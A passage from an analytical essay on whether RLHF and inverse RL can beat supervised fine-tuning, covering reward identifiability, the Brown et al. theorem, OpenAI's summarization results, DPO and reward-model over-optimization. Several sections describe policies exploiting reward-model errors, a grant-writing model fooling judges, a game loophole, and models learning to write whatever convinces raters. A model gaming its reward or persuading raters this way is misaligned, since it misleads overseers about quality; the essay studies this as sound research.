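Wei argued that inverse RL had not replaced SFT mainly because of the computation needed to sample new replies for every reward update, since the old ones no longer represent the policy. In SFT, the model can process all the tokens of a demonstration at once, but to write a 500-token reply it has to run about 500 times in sequence. Strictly, inverse RL should also fully optimize the policy before every reward update. Fanconi and colleagues say this nested problem takes a lot of computation for language models, and like the other groups they alternate between small updates to the reward and the policy.

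Using a judge makes training take more computation, because developers have to run it on every reply. On the number-combining task, Bou and colleagues got 71.8% with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters. To overtake the checker, they needed a judge of 32 billion parameters and 4,000 training steps. For the grant abstracts, they used a judge of 235 billion parameters to train a model of 32 billion. Developers can discard the judge after training.

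Still, the objection is weaker than it was in January 2024. Developers who use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks already sample replies in bulk, so for them inverse RL mostly adds the work of the judge. Unstable training may now be the bigger obstacle, since the grant-writing model's success at fooling judges rose and fell repeatedly during training.

### Can behaviour reveal what people value?

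Inverse RL appeals to value learning researchers because it promises to separate what people want from how well they pursue it. The difficulty, which Ng and Russell pointed out from the start in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no other behaviour could score higher.

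More varied observations can narrow the set of possible rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that if an agent chooses with some randomness, an observer can identify its reward by watching it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Text offers little variety in environments, because writing a token always just adds that token to the text.

People also make mistakes, and this is a harder problem. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe a person as a pair, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into behaviour, including all biases and errors. Suppose an annotator who is nearly always accurate writes that the first moon landing was in 1968. The annotator may have wanted to be accurate and slipped, or may have wanted to write exactly those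 words and did. A third possibility is that the annotator wants to mislead people, nearly always fails, and succeeded this time. We can extend each explanation to predict everything the annotator will ever write, and then no further observation can tell them apart. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward.

Scientists usually deal with such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. The explanation that people want exactly what they do is among the simplest, because it needs no account of their biases. The explanation with the opposite reward is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. This part of the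 argument depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, which they leave partly to intuition.

They conclude that a machine needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A model pretrained on human writing may have learned some of them, but something would still have to make it apply them.

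In practice, inverse RL methods rely on an assumption about how people act. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists the three standard ones, all of which treat people as doing what is best for them, apart from some random noise. That is wrong in most real situations. RLHF makes a similar assumption in its formula for how annotators choose between two replies, so collecting comparisons instead of demonstrations does not avoid the problem.

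The ambiguity is mostly harmless for pure imitation, because each candidate reward function, paired with its own planner, produces the same behaviour. The candidates lead to different behaviour when a developer pairs them with a better planner than the demonstrator's or uses them in a new setting. Wei warns in the 2025 post that most methods extract a single reward function even when the data can't determine one, which can cause trouble when the reward is used in a different environment.

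## Can RLHF do better than the people it learns from?

Wei's two conditions for outperforming the demonstrations, an accurate reward and demonstrations with room for improvement, come from a theorem about robots and video games. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved that a policy trained on a learned reward is certain to beat the demonstrator if

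$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\mathcal{D})\;>\;\epsilon_{\Phi}+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_{\infty}}{1-\gamma}$$

The left-hand side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the best possible total reward minus the average total reward of the demonstrations. On the right, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state. It counts twice because the learned reward may be too low in every state the best policy visits and too high in every state the trained policy visits. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ sums these errors over all the discounted steps. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ accounts for imperfect policy training. The theorem treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For each feature, the trained policy and the best policy may accumulate different amounts, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest of these differences.

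With $\gamma=0.9$ and a largest error of 0.05, the second term is $2\times0.05/0.1=1$. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so even with perfect policy training the demonstrator must fall short by more than 1, a tenth of the maximum. RLHF usually gives a whole reply one score, so there is only one step and the second term drops to 0.1.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so RLHF can beat its data even when the condition fails. Suppose annotators write moon landing replies A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the true rewards are 0, 2 and −2. The annotators' average reward is 0.4, which is 1.6 below the best reply. Now add a nonsense reply that is truly worth −2, that the reward model scores at 10, and that the reference model writes once in a billion replies. The largest error is 12 and the second term is 24, so the condition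 fails by a wide margin. But if the reward model scores A, B and C correctly and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective writes the nonsense less than once in 100,000 replies. Its average true reward is about 1.56, compared with 0.4 for the annotators.

### Beating demonstrators without human comparisons

The same paper gives reason to doubt the claim in Wei's table that inverse RL cannot outperform its data. Brown and colleagues introduce D-REX, a method that starts from demonstrations alone. It trains a clone to imitate the demonstrator, then makes the clone take random actions more and more often, on the assumption that more randomness means worse behaviour. This produces a large set of ranked examples without anyone having to rank them. D-REX learns a reward from these rankings with essentially the same formula that RLHF uses for human choices, then uses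 that reward to train a new policy.

On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, the new policy beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. In Beam Rider it scored 7,220, against 2,216 for the best demonstration. It did much worse than the best demonstration at Pong, and its very high score in Q\*bert came from a known loophole in the game. Brown and colleagues report the best of three training runs, which overstates how well the method typically performs. Even so, a policy can outperform its demonstrations if the developer has another way to tell better behavior from worse, such as human comparisons.

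Comparisons also contain information that a demonstration lacks. If an annotator writes reply B, the demonstration suggests that B is best but does not rank the alternatives, A and C. Under simplifying assumptions, Brown and colleagues prove that each random comparison halves the set of remaining wrong reward functions, so seven would remove about 99% of them. This is an ideal rate, because real comparisons are not random and overlap a great deal.

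### What the Llama 2 figure can support

Wei's evidence that SFT comes close to RLHF was the *Llama 2* figure discussed earlier. The model labelled "Mix", which Wei took to be the pretrained model, is more likely an early SFT model. According to *Llama 2*, Meta began SFT with public instruction data, then set aside millions of outside examples in favour of fewer, better ones from its own vendors. If "Mix" was trained on the broader collection, its much lower scores reflect the lower quality of those demonstrations.

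Meta tracked its progress mostly with its own reward models, which it also used for training, and warns that these may favour its models. If one of them produced the scores in this figure, the figure probably overstates how much better the RLHF models are than the SFT ones. That would support Wei's argument that SFT had already come close.

But it wouldn't show that the remaining gain came from correcting exposure bias. Meta explains the gain by saying that annotators vary, that SFT copies their worst writing along with their best, and that the reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores. That process would make bad answers rarer, but so would correcting exposure bias. Meta also compared 180 answers from its annotators with samples from the SFT model and was surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. If the SFT model already wrote about as well as its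 annotators, exposure bias wasn't hurting it much, and any large improvement after that had to come from going beyond the demonstrations.

### Summaries that beat the human ones

A better test compares a model's output directly with the human writing it learned from. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posts' writers had added. They trained some models by SFT on those summaries and others by RLHF, then hired people to choose between a model's summary and the post writer's.

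People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their results by about five points. Even after that correction, people preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries about 65% of the time. Raters also gave 45% of that model's summaries the top overall mark, compared with 23% of the human summaries and 20% of those from an SFT model of the same size.

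A perfect imitator of the human summaries would win about half of its comparisons with them, so correcting exposure bias could lift a model from 43% to around 50%, but 65% needs another explanation. Always picking the most probable token, as all the models did, can also make an imitator slightly better than its data by smoothing out individual writers' slips. But the large SFT model wrote this way too and still lost more often than it won.

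The demonstrators were Reddit users summarizing their own posts, without the training and supervision OpenAI gave its raters, so they were not hard to beat and Wei's second condition was easily met. Stiennon and colleagues paid for thousands of hours of comparisons and say they could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations for an SFT baseline. The result shows that RLHF can beat the demonstrations it starts from, but it is still unknown whether it would beat SFT on the best summaries the same money could buy. A later reproduction, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), also found large gains that grew with model size, using the same kind of data and GPT-3.5 as the judge.

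### Is an accurate reward model "highly unlikely"?

Wei's main reason for pessimism is over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score after true quality has stopped rising. To measure this, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for diverging from the SFT model, and had people judge the resulting summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with further training people liked them less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

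PARED had a similar problem when its reward was frozen. Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning produces replies unlike those the reward model was trained to judge. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar prompts and even more sensitive to unfamiliar replies.

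Beren Millidge argued nearly the opposite in a May 2024 blog post. Contrary to a common worry in AI safety, Millidge expects an AI's values to carry over to new situations better than its abilities do, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Millidge also points out that a reward model is often just a small addition to a large language model, and that a cautious system can treat anything it is unsure about as bad.

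The point about size is weaker than it looks, because the small addition relies on what the large model has learned. But there is evidence for the broader claim. OpenAI's larger reward model, trained only on Reddit summaries, agreed with people's choices between summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, while people agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. The model also picked a human-written summary over a copy with the participants' roles swapped 97% of the time.

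Millidge concedes that a reward model may still have weaknesses that a policy could find, especially if the policy is much more powerful than the reward model and trains against it without restraint. This covers most of Wei's worry. A reward model can be accurate on nearly all new text but wrong about the few replies it scores highest, and training pushes the policy toward those replies.

Wei is surely right that no reward model for text will meet the theorem's standard, which counts the worst error anywhere. In practice, the reward model needs to be accurate on the replies the policy comes to write before training stops. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on only 63% of test pairs, but on 81% of those where they had called one reply significantly better. Meta argues that these clear cases matter most for improving the policy. Meta also kept retraining the reward model, and *Llama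 2* reports no sign that scores and human preferences had diverged.

### Why have a separate reward model at all?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from comparisons, so it too can go beyond the demonstrations. It relies on the exact solution of the RLHF objective given earlier. Solving that for the reward gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

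where $c(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt and cancels when we compare two. DPO puts this expression into the formula for annotators' choices and trains the policy directly. In the example above, the trained policy writes B 78% of the time and A 21%, against 30% and 60% for the reference model. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives a reward gap of $\log(0.78/0.30)-\log(0.21/0.60)\approx2$, which is the gap we started from.

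Training a reward model first, as RLHF does, has no obvious advantage over training the policy directly on human comparisons. The reward model learns from the same comparisons, and no person has judged the new replies it scores. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions and training finds the true optimum.

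They then tested this on the Reddit summaries, using small open models called Pythia. They trained one policy on the human comparisons with ordinary DPO. For the other, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the top and bottom ones. Both policies had the same training algorithm, settings and number of steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second policy's win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher than the first's as the researchers varied the amount of data. A round of the second method also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without new human data.

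Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. The penalty for leaving the reference model was the same in both cases, so it could not be the cause. Nearly tripling the training data with new prompts, labelled by the reward model, barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimization easier. They also doubt the standard argument from exposure bias. A driver can learn to steer back onto the road, but it is unclear what recovering from a mistake would mean for a language model, which cannot normally delete what it has written. Their objection seems too strong to me as a general rule, since a model can correct itself in its next sentence, but a summary of fewer than 50 tokens leaves little room for that.

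They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Their example is a maze. To judge a route, you only need to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze you need to know the right direction at every junction. A simpler rule takes fewer examples to learn, so there may be enough comparisons to learn a good judge but too few to learn a good writer. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

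If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When the task was to write two-word summaries, the reward model added only about one percentage point. In the other test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with the human one. You can't judge by that measure without knowing the human summary, and once you know it you can copy it out. The reward model brought no improvement here, although further ordinary DPO still helped slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

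The two-word test doesn't rule out exposure bias, because errors have no room to build up over two words. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by exposure bias, since those summaries were of normal length, but the reward model would have been just as useless if it had never learned the measure. All of these results also come from one task and fairly small models. Still, they are more direct evidence than Wei had on what the reward model contributes, and they favour Millidge's view that judging is the easier skill.

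### Teaching by judging

Comparisons are attractive for value learning because they let people teach what they can recognize but not do. But the reward model learns people's judgement, including its errors. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the original. The model learned to copy, and the researchers thought the results were fairly poor. For their own project, they trained raters closely, until the raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The reward model still introduced its own error. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

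Combining several people's judgements causes a different problem. Suppose one annotator ranks three replies A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can score A above B, B above C and C above A. Swamy and colleagues note that differences between raters often produce such cycles, and suggest models that predict which of two replies raters will prefer without scoring each reply.

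Developers also choose which judgements to train on. Meta excluded from its safety data every case in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer replies anyway. That may well be a sensible rule, but the resulting reward model reflects Meta's view of safety as well as the annotators' choices.

Comparisons stop working when people cannot tell which answer is better. A reader can check a summary against a short post, but few could check a long technical argument. A policy trained on their choices would learn to write whatever convinces them. Stiennon and colleagues suggest training other AI systems to help people judge answers.
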